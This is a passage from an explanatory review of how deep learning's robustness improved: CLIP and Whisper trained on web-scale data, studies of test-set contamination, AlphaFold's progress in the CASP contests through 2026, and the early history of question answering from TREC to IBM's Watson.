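The score sᵢⱼ measures how well picture i fits caption j. It is the cosine of the angle between their two lists, multiplied by a scaling factor that training also adjusts. Each picture and each caption then contributes an error:

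error for picture i = −ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(sᵢⱼ) over all captions j )

error for caption i = −ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(sⱼᵢ) over all pictures j )

Training lowers the average of all these errors. This is called a contrastive objective because it contrasts each true pair with the false ones. Suppose a batch has only three pairs, with these invented scores:

| | "our dog at the beach" | "grandma's teapot" | "waiting for the bus" |
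|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Photo of a teapot | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Photo of a bus | 1 | 0 | 2 |

For the dog photo, the exponentials are 20.1, 1 and 2.7, so its own caption gets a probability of 20.1 ÷ 23.8, or 84%. The matching captions for the teapot and bus photos each get 67%. When the probabilities are calculated down the columns instead, the matching photos get 84%, 79% and 58%. The figure for the bus caption is lowest because that caption also fits the other two photos moderately well. The average of the six errors is 0.32, compared with 1.10 for pure guessing and 0 for perfect matching. Training would raise the three scores on the diagonal and lower the rest.

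OpenAI first tried to make the network predict the caption's text, but matching pictures with captions was 4 to 10 times more efficient. Matching also gives a simple way to classify pictures. To separate dogs from cats, a user writes "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the text with the higher score for each picture. This use is called zero-shot because the model has not trained on the examples that come with the test.

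### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet's standard test. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| Test pictures | ImageNet-trained network | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Black-and-white sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 25.2 | 60.2 |
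| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult (ImageNet-A) | 2.7 | 77.1 |

Scores can be compared between the two columns but not between rows, because some of the tests have far fewer categories than ImageNet, which makes them easier. ImageNet-A includes only photographs that a network much like the one in the first column had got wrong, so the result on it overstates CLIP's advantage. Even without ImageNet-A, the improvement is far larger than any in Taori and colleagues' study. On ImageNetV2, however, CLIP still lost six points, about half the usual loss, whereas people lose almost nothing.

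OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company's introduction to the model, compares earlier networks to a student who revises for an exam using only past years' questions. To test this idea, the developers trained a simple classifier on the lists of numbers CLIP produces from pictures, using ImageNet's labelled examples. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven tests with natural shifts fell slightly, so most of the gain was specific to ImageNet. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, whose creators had copied ImageNet's procedure, and fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet.

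### The cause of CLIP's robustness

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, and many people suspected that learning from language made it robust. Alex Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

To isolate the effect of language, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training pictures. One picture of a payphone, for example, was titled "A Phone Call at Night". They trained one network on the pictures with this text, as CLIP does, and another on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same line as other ImageNet models, so the text added no effective robustness.

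They then did the reverse, keeping varied pictures and removing nearly all the language. They used about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures, on which CLIP's method does produce robust models. They trained a network first on the pictures alone, then on ordinary labels obtained by searching the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP's method. Its effective robustness was about the same as that of the model trained with CLIP's method.

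Two other possible explanations also failed. Networks trained with contrastive objectives on ImageNet's pictures had little or no effective robustness. More than a hundred variations in the wording of the categories, some with random words added, changed effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would have. The remaining explanation was the choice of training pictures. Fang and colleagues argue that captions matter indirectly, because they let developers use a wide range of pictures without paying anyone to label them.

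*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that these experiments used models with low accuracy, and it still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. The experiments also don't show which property of the pictures matters. Variety is the most likely one, since experiments with random subsets of ImageNet had already ruled out size alone.

### People and networks on distorted pictures

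*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks, including CLIP, with 90 people in a laboratory. The 17 sets of pictures included sketches, silhouettes and photographs with noise, blur or low contrast. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog, giving 85,120 answers in all.

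The best networks were more accurate than people on most of the sets of distorted pictures. Larger training collections had the biggest effect. Standard networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures beat a more advanced design trained on ImageNet's usual one million. The comparison favoured the networks in one respect, because people saw each picture only briefly before a pattern interrupted further processing. Most of the distortions were also artificial, so the result is weaker evidence that brittleness had been removed than CLIP's scores on natural shifts.

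Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether people and networks failed on the same pictures. Two viewers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, and some agreement arises by chance. Error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a network are each right 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 76%, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A value of 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

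Networks mostly failed on different pictures than people did. Most networks failed on the same pictures as each other, even when their training methods differed greatly. More training data brought the networks' errors closer to people's on some sets of pictures but not others. A network can therefore match people's average accuracy and still fail on pictures that people find easy.

### Whisper's training data

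OpenAI took the same approach to speech. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts, compared with about 12,000 hours for Deep Speech 2. Of Whisper's total, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and 125,000 hours paired non-English speech with English translations. The team used a standard transformer so that the results would not reflect improvements in model design.

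Varied audio makes a recogniser more robust, but bad transcripts do not, so the team filtered them:

- They removed transcripts that other speech recognisers had apparently written, because Whisper would have learned those programs' habits. Text entirely in capitals or without a single comma was a giveaway.
- A program identified the language of each recording. If the transcript was in a different language, they discarded the pair, unless the transcript was in English, in which case they used it as an example of translation.
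- They removed near-duplicate transcripts.
- After training a first version, they looked for large sources on which it made many errors and inspected these by hand. Many of the transcripts were incomplete or out of step with the audio.

Some errors remained in the collection. It had 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish, but most of this was English speech with English captions, which the program had mislabeled.

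Whisper processes audio in 30-second pieces. Before any text, it outputs markers for the language (or the absence of speech), then the task (transcription or translation) and whether to include times. One network thus does work that had often required a chain of separate programs. Because many web transcripts name the speaker, early versions also inserted guesses at speakers' names, which were nearly always wrong. The team corrected this by briefly training the model on transcripts without speaker names.

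### Whisper's accuracy on unfamiliar recordings

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on LibriSpeech, the standard collection of audiobook recordings. The two had the same word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test. Whisper was not trained on the training examples supplied with any of the tests. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Recordings | LibriSpeech-trained network | Whisper | Reduction in errors |
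|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, clean | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Audiobooks, difficult | 6.2 | 5.2 | 16 |
| Newspaper text read aloud | 7.7 | 3.9 | 49 |
| Volunteers reading sentences (Common Voice) | 29.9 | 9.0 | 70 |
| Interviews in African American English (CORAAL) | 35.6 | 16.2 | 54 |
| Telephone calls (Switchboard) | 28.3 | 13.8 | 51 |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8 | 25.5 | 61 |
| Meetings, one distant microphone (AMI) | 67.6 | 36.4 | 46 |

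Whisper and the other network did equally well on clean audiobooks, but on the 13 other tests Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average. Its advantage was smallest on the difficult audiobooks, which most resembled the other network's training data.

Tests with background noise gave a similar result. Radford and colleagues added noise from a busy pub to audiobook recordings and compared Whisper with 14 models trained wholly or partly on LibriSpeech. Many of those models outperformed Whisper when the noise was faint, but Whisper beat them all once the speech had less than ten times the power of the noise.

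Whisper also came much closer to the robustness of people. Models trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a human listener on clean audiobooks made about twice as many errors as that listener on other recordings. The best Whisper models' estimated performance was within the margin of error of the human score, although that score came from a single person. A separate test compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The four services that used only people were less than one percentage point better, and the one that gave its transcribers computer assistance was 1.15 points better.

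On Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone calls, Whisper had an error rate of 13.8%, compared with between 5% and 6% for IBM's 2017 system and the company's human transcribers. The studies prepared and scored the transcripts differently, so part of the gap may come from punctuation, spelling or the treatment of hesitations. Specialised training probably still gave an advantage on such recordings.

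Most of the benefit for English came from a small part of the data. Versions of Whisper trained on random portions of the collection had these average error rates on 12 English tests:

| Hours of training audio, all languages | Average English error rate |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

A random sample of web audio is already varied, which may explain why the gains from more data shrink so early. Radford and colleagues suggest that English recognition was approaching human accuracy, or that the model was too small or trained too briefly to benefit from all the data.

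For other languages, the amount of data mattered more. The error rate roughly halved for each 16-fold increase in training audio in that language. By this rule, a language with 100 hours of audio would have four times the error rate of one with 25,600 hours. Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean had higher error rates than the rule predicts.

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) concludes that large, diverse data can be a powerful substitute for curated collections. But Whisper's developers put work into filtering its training transcripts, which suggests that such data only partly replaces curation.

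### Translation into and out of more languages

Translation systems had relied on web text for years, but most languages have few translated sentences online. *No Language Left Behind*, a project at Meta, aimed to cover more than 200 languages with one system. A multilingual network can use what it learns from one language to translate a related one, which helps when examples are scarce.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes how the team searched the web for sentences in different languages that seemed to mean the same thing, which yielded hundreds of millions of training pairs. They also paid for human translations, using some as a small set of reliable training examples for 43 languages and others to build Flores-200, a test covering all the languages. Because many languages had so few examples, the team also worked to prevent overfitting.

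On a standard test of translating speech into English, Whisper scored 29.1 BLEU, compared with 25.2 for the best earlier system. It did so without using the test's 861 hours of training examples, having learned instead from 68,000 hours of noisier web examples in the same languages. Its lead was largest for the languages with the least data in the test's training set, and it was slightly behind on those with the most.

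General language models need even fewer translated sentences, because they learn mainly by predicting ordinary text, which is far more plentiful. This helps less with languages that are rare in that text, as Llama 2's difficulty with Hebrew showed. Wider training clearly extended the range of languages that models could translate. These results are weaker evidence that it helped with unfamiliar kinds of text, where Koehn and Knowles had found the worst failures.

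### Did the training data contain the test?

These results may not show that models handle unfamiliar inputs better, because the web contains sketches, odd camera angles and noisy recordings. Pictures that were unfamiliar to an ImageNet network may have resembled CLIP's training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that models like CLIP were probably trained on most existing kinds of test picture, and calls for harder tests.

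CLIP's score on handwritten digits supports the objection. OpenAI reports 88% accuracy, compared with 99.75% for people, and cites the result as an example of poor performance on pictures that the training data did not cover. Networks had been reading handwritten digits since 1989, so the task was not especially difficult.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the objection by removing training pictures that closely resembled test pictures and training CLIP again. OpenAI had not released its own collection, so they used LAION, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. LAION contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the test sketches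 that had duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those with no close match.

The researchers started with about 200 million LAION pictures, after removing repetitive ones. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that one. This left a collection no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet was. They also added ImageNet's own training pictures.

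| Test | Pictures removed | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.3 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.3 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |

An ordinary ImageNet-trained network with the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP would get about 14% on the sketches. CLIP got 44.8% without the close matches, so those matches accounted for only a small part of its lead. They made practically no difference on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

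But the procedure removed only the closest matches. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have measured performance on a completely unfamiliar kind of picture.

A follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), separated LAION images into about 57 million natural photographs and 16 million renditions, such as drawings. CLIP models trained only on the photographs did significantly worse on renditions than models trained on equally large mixed collections, and the gap appeared at every size tested. Performance on renditions therefore depends heavily on seeing some drawings during training, even if it depends much less on seeing a drawing of the same object.

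*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) distinguishes two abilities. Domain generalisation is coping with a style entirely absent from training. Compositional generalisation is recognising a known object in a known style when training never paired them, such as a sketched dog after training on sketched cats and photographed dogs. Models in the 2023 experiment could have relied on compositional generalisation. The 2024 experiment tested domain generalisation and found it much weaker.

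*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on real images containing combinations of concepts that never appeared together in its training data. How often the individual concepts appeared in training predicted how well CLIP handled the new combinations.

### Whether wide coverage counts as a cure

Defenders of the recurring-pattern thesis can say that deep learning still works reliably only under certain conditions, which have merely grown to cover most of the internet. The old brittleness returned outside those conditions, as with digits or languages with little recorded speech.

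One reply is that people have wide experience too. An adult who recognises a sketched dog has seen thousands of drawings, and one who follows an unfamiliar accent has heard many other accents. It would be odd to call a network robust only if it could manage without such experience. Whisper also needs no retraining when its user moves to another room.

The disagreement is partly about which claim is being tested. If the claim is that deep learning can handle any unfamiliar input, the experiments with renditions are strong evidence against it. But the thesis's prediction that AI would stay fragile until the next paradigm was much less accurate for English speech and common objects. The improvement there came from changing the data, using kinds of networks that already existed in 2017.

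Wide coverage is still a weaker achievement than the scores suggest, because it depends on what is online. A hospital with an unusual type of scan, or a community whose language is rarely recorded, benefits much less. Wide coverage also does not by itself make the remaining errors easy to notice. Whisper, for example, sometimes outputs fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

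## 1994 to 2026: protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. DNA specifies the order of the residues, so the sequence is easy to read, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. In 2020, public databases held about 180 million sequences but only about 170,000 structures, according to *AlphaFold* (2020), an announcement by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

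Structure prediction means computing a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. No person can do this by eye, so predictions are judged against laboratory experiments. Earlier programs were brittle in a familiar way, doing well on proteins that resembled ones with known shapes and badly on the rest.

### The CASP contest and its score

In 1994 John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which takes place every two years. Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just determined but not published, or are about to determine. Research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the experimental ones. CASP now receives tens of thousands of predictions per round from more than 100 research centres (CASP, 2026).

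Unlike ImageNet's test pictures, CASP's proteins are new each time, and the answers are secret. A new protein can still closely resemble a published one, so the organisers sort the targets partly by whether a similar known structure exists.

The main score is the global distance test (GDT). *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines it in ångströms (Å), or tenths of a nanometre; the same paper takes the percentage of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions and averages the four:

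GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

Suppose a prediction for a protein of 100 residues places 70 within 1 Å, 85 within 2 Å, 93 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. Its GDT is the average of these four figures, 348 ÷ 4 = 87. Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with experimental results.

### Dependence on a known relative

Proteins that share an ancestor usually have similar shapes, even when many of their residues differ, so the most reliable method was to find a relative with a known structure and use it as a template. Without one, programs had to attempt what CASP calls free modelling. *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction* describes the traditional approach, which assembled the structure from small fragments and used a statistical energy function to choose between arrangements.

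Early protein structure prediction seldom worked well. Predictions of moderately difficult proteins improved slowly from the mid-1990s until 2016, but the difficult ones remained intractable, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. A typical protein has too many possible shapes to try them all; Cyrus Levinthal estimated the number at 10³⁰⁰ in 1969. Simulating the physics of folding took too much computation even for moderately sized proteins, and the available models of the forces were not accurate enough.

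### Co-evolution and the first AlphaFold

Researchers got around the missing template by comparing related sequences whose structures were also unknown. If two residues attract each other because they have opposite charges, a mutation that reverses one charge may make the protein fold badly until another mutation reverses the other. Over many generations, the two positions tend to change together.

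Take four related proteins, and write +1 or −1 for the charge at each position:

| | Protein A | Protein B | Protein C | Protein D | Sum of products with position 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 12 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Position 80 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Position 95 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Positions 12 and 80 always have opposite charges, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein even though they are far apart in the chain. Positions 12 and 95 vary independently. Four proteins could easily show this pattern by chance, so the method needs many related proteins.

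At first, neural networks used these patterns to predict which residues were in contact. In 2018 three groups, including DeepMind, extended this to distances. Their networks gave each pair of residues a probability for each of many distance ranges. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that DeepMind's system, AlphaFold, ranked first in that year's CASP. AlphaFold used a convolutional network of the general type used for images, with 21 million weights, trained on about 29,000 proteins. A separate procedure then adjusted a model of the chain until it fitted the predicted distances, so the system was still a pipeline.

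AlphaFold produced high-accuracy structures for 24 of the 43 free-modelling targets, according to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*. This was a large advance, though it left 19 targets without high-accuracy structures.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind completely redesigned AlphaFold for the next contest, CASP14. AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 on the free-modelling ones. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group.

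*Protein Structure Prediction*, a review, lists TM-scores that show how much each method depended on templates. TM-scores run from 0 to 1, and a value above 0.5 generally means that the overall fold is right.

| Method | Easy templates (22 targets) | Free modelling (23 targets) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| BAKER | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| FEIG-R2 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
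| Zhang-Server | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Yang-Server | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

AlphaFold 2 did about as well without a template as its competitors did with an easy one. The drops may be somewhat exaggerated, because the organisers sorted the targets partly by how well groups had predicted them, so a protein that most groups got wrong was more likely to be classed as free modelling.

AlphaFold 2's results were so good that the assessors wondered whether its team had cheated. One target provided a check, because nobody had solved its structure and so there was no answer to leak. It was a membrane protein from a single-celled organism. The biologist Andrei Lupas and his group had X-ray data on it but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* gives AlphaFold 2's GDT on this protein as about 80, against about 55 for the next best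 groups. Lupas's group used AlphaFold 2's prediction to solve the structure.

CASP14 scored only 87 pieces of protein, so Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on structures published after its training data ended. On 3,144 chains without a close template, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å. This is good evidence that the old failure no longer affected most single proteins. Users also did not have to retrain the network for each new protein family.

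### How AlphaFold 2 works

The program first searches databases for related sequences and arranges them in an alignment, in which each row is a protein and each column is a position in the chain. It can also use the known structures of related proteins if it finds any, but it does not need them.

The program builds two tables of numbers from the alignment. One has an entry for every residue in every related sequence. The other, the pair representation, has an entry for every pair of residues in the target and comes to describe their relative positions. The program updates both tables in 48 successive blocks of layers. For each pair of residues, each block multiplies the numbers for the two corresponding columns of the alignment, sums the products over all the sequences, much as in the table of charges above, and adds the result to the pair's entry. Training determines which properties the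 numbers stand for. The pair entries also influence how attention combines information within the alignment.

The pair entries also have to fit together. If residues 10 and 50 are 5 Å apart and residues 50 and 90 are 6 Å apart, then residues 10 and 90 cannot be more than 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 has special layers for such triangles. To update the entry for residues i and j, one kind of layer computes, in essence,

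sum over all residues k of (aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ)

where a and b come from the current entries for the other two sides of each triangle. Nothing in this formula forces the distances to be consistent, but it gives the network an easy way to learn to make them so.

The structure module then turns the tables into coordinates. It treats each residue as a small rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module repeatedly moves and turns them. It is allowed to break the chain, so it can correct one part without moving the rest. Its calculations give the same shape whichever way the protein is facing, so the network does not have to learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein.

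Finally, the program feeds its results back into the network and runs it again, a step called recycling. Jumper and colleagues followed the developing structure through four rounds. The network found the right shape for one protein within the first few layers, but for ORF8, a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged the pieces several times and needed nearly all the layers.

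A conventional physics program can tidy the finished structure by removing impossible bonds and overlaps. This makes the structure neater but no more accurate.

### The confidence score

AlphaFold 2 also gives every residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the prediction reproduces the distances between that residue and its surroundings. The network learns to make this estimate during training, when the true structure is available for comparison.

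On 10,795 recent protein chains, Jumper and colleagues fitted this line:

actual score = 0.997 × predicted score − 1.17

A chain with a predicted score of 80 would have an actual score of about 79 on average. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.76, so the two could differ considerably for an individual chain. Even so, a biologist can usually tell which parts of a prediction to distrust.

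AlphaFold 2's own confidence score remained useful in CASP16, the 2024 contest, where one group supplied about 8,040 predictions per target and others tried to pick the best. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that picking by this score typically lost about 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the best independent methods lost about 0.05. Scores for the places where two proteins meet are harder to interpret. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) presents a fitted correction that converts them into probabilities that the predicted contact is good enough.

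### Curated data and built-in geometry

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories had determined one at a time over decades, whereas CLIP and Whisper learned from the web. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which was modest for a leading system of the time. Its designers built far more knowledge of the subject into the network than those of CLIP and Whisper did, through features such as the triangle layers and the treatment of rotation.

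The contrast is less sharp for data without labels. One of the databases that AlphaFold 2 searches covers 2.2 billion protein sequences, many of them from DNA in soil and seawater. When Jumper and colleagues removed this database, mean GDT on the CASP14 targets fell by 0.4 points. Removing another large database instead lowered it by 0.7 points, and removing both lowered it by 6.1. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, presumably because no other database contained relatives of those proteins.

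The team also made extra training examples by using an early version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences. They trained the final network on a mixture of the early version's confident predictions and real structures, which improved accuracy considerably.

### Single proteins in CASP16

By 2024 there was little left to gain on single proteins. The best predictions improved slightly between 2020 and 2022 and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, which Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute mainly to the limited accuracy of the experiments. For three targets, an assessor could use the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structure. In *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025) call single-protein prediction largely solved.

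Large proteins were the main remaining difficulty. Of 54 scored proteins or parts of proteins, 21 had no prediction with a GDT of 90 or more, and only three of those 21 came from targets with fewer than 500 residues.

### Proteins with few relatives

AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and improves little beyond about 100. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape, but not to refine it. This is a milder form of the old brittleness, because the program no longer needs a related protein with a known structure but usually still needs the sequences of related proteins.

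AlphaFold 2 predicted ORF8 accurately even though the protein has very few known relatives. CASP16 had too few such proteins to measure how having few relatives affects accuracy. On seven CASP16 targets, three of them viral proteins, AlphaFold 2 scored more than 10 GDT points below its successor, AlphaFold 3. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 3 may depend less on a good alignment.

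Antibody binding is also hard to predict, because an antibody and the molecule it binds have not evolved together over long periods and so have no matching changes to find. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that one group succeeded on more than 60% of the eight antibody targets. The group combined a traditional physics-based method for fitting molecules together with many AlphaFold runs. With only eight targets, the success rate is very uncertain.

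Other protein complexes are easier to predict, but even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of all the complexes in CASP16 with high accuracy.

Deep learning has less data to learn from for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds. In CASP16, nearly all predictions of RNA structures were poor unless a template existed, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is the small number of known structures. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

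### Proteins with more than one shape

Some proteins switch between shapes, for instance when they bind another molecule. A few refold part of the chain into a different structure. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, but a single structure doesn't fully describe a protein that has two.

CASP16 had ten targets that each take several distinct shapes, and some of these targets included RNA or DNA. The assessors counted five as partial successes, but groups accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one, a barrel-shaped protein that bends part of its wall inwards to hold a smaller molecule. The Protein Data Bank contained distant relatives of this protein in the same state, so the programs may have relied on a known example.

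Another test used a flexible link of six residues between two parts of a bacterial protein. The link has no single shape, so groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes, with the share of time it spends in each. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental measurement.

The effects of mutations are also hard to predict, because replacing one residue barely changes the alignment. A program that relies on the alignment may well predict the old shape when the mutation has produced a new one. But in 2022 several groups correctly predicted that a single mutation would make parts of a protein change places, an arrangement not seen before. One case is not enough to show how often such predictions succeed.

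### Drug molecules and the question of physics

AlphaFold 3 (2024) also predicts how proteins bind DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It places the atoms by diffusion, starting from random positions and removing the randomness step by step. If it has learned the physics of binding rather than mostly recalling similar examples, its predictions should stay accurate for unfamiliar drugs and proteins.

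Two drug companies gave CASP16 the structures of 228 combinations of a protein and a small molecule. AlphaFold 3 beat every participating group, with a median error just over 1 Å, though large failures raised its average error to nearly 2 Å. Researchers usually count an error below 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider 1 Å a more realistic threshold for chemists deciding what to make next. About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met the stricter threshold.

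These proteins were well studied, and the Protein Data Bank already contained pieces similar to many of the molecules. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which such methods were far less accurate on new combinations, as would be expected if the models relied heavily on similar examples.

Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were much worse. The measure was Kendall's τ, which compares the predicted order with the true one:

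τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

The result was 0.42, which means about 71% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the groups the experimental structures did not help, so the programs' errors in placing the molecules were not the only problem.

*State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* provides some evidence on the other side. Researchers gave AlphaFold candidate structures from CASP14 without any related sequences, and it ranked them better than every method entered in the contest for that task. AlphaFold must have learned something general about which shapes suit which sequences, though not necessarily the physics of binding.

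Jumper and colleagues report a result that fits either view. AlphaFold 2 correctly arranged the residues around a zinc atom, although its output does not include zinc. In a physical simulation without the zinc, nothing would hold those residues in place. The network had presumably learned that residues in this pattern usually surround a metal.

More data may settle some of this. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, describes 717 new structures of proteins with bound molecules, released to test these models. The project that released them hopes to produce 500,000 within five years.

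### CASP17 and newer systems

The organisers of CASP17, the 2026 contest, concentrated on the remaining failures: antibodies, drug molecules, RNA and DNA, and proteins that have several shapes, are large, or have few relatives. CASP told laboratories, as a rule of thumb, that a protein was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3 could model it well. Lower scores than in earlier rounds would therefore not mean that the methods had got worse.

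The results conference opened in Rome on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. Rankings alone do not show whether its antibody predictions came close to experimental accuracy.

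AlphaFold 3 also has stronger competitors now. Tamarind Bio, which runs such models for customers, reports in a blog post, *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, that ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE all beat it in the company's own tests.

General-purpose AI agents can also predict structures, but they depend heavily on known examples. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) found that leading coding agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but far worse when they could not. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, a task for which AlphaFold 2's confidence score works very well.

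## 1999 to 2026: answering questions on any subject

Open-domain question answering means answering factual questions without knowing the topics in advance. A system has to handle any wording and any kind of answer. As with AlphaFold 2's predictions, its answers are much more useful if it can also identify the ones that are likely to be wrong.

### The TREC contests

In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added a question-answering contest to TREC, its annual Text REtrieval Conference. *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation* (Voorhees and Tice) calls it the first large-scale test of systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. The most accurate systems found a correct response to more than two thirds of the questions, according to NIST's *Overview*. Simple word matching was good enough when a response could be as long as a paragraph, but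 systems needed more analysis when the limit was 50 characters.

Xerox's system gave a correct short answer among its top five for 45% of the questions. The system's developer lists "What X?" questions among the difficult ones in NIST's *Proceedings*. To answer "What river…?", for example, a program has to identify which names in a passage are rivers.

Later systems were fitted closely to the TREC contest, as two results in *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) show. IBM's PIQUANT, one of the leading entries, got about 33% of TREC questions right. After four weeks of adaptation, it got 13% right on clues from *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. OpenEphyra, an open-source system, fell from 45% on TREC questions to less than 15% on the clues. The clues' different wording explains only part of these drops, because the clues were also harder and OpenEphyra had searched the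 live web for its TREC answers.

### A clue in Watson's pipeline

*Jeopardy!* contestants press a buzzer if they want to answer a clue. A right answer adds the clue's value to their score and a wrong one subtracts it, so they need to know when to stay silent. IBM built Watson to play this game. It would handle the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" roughly as follows:

1. Question analysis: several programs parse the clue and identify "he" as the word that the answer should replace.
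2. Search: Watson sends queries to its own store of encyclopaedias, news articles, databases and other sources. It had no internet access during play.
3. Candidate answers: it extracts several hundred names and phrases from the results, and quick checks reduce them to about 100.
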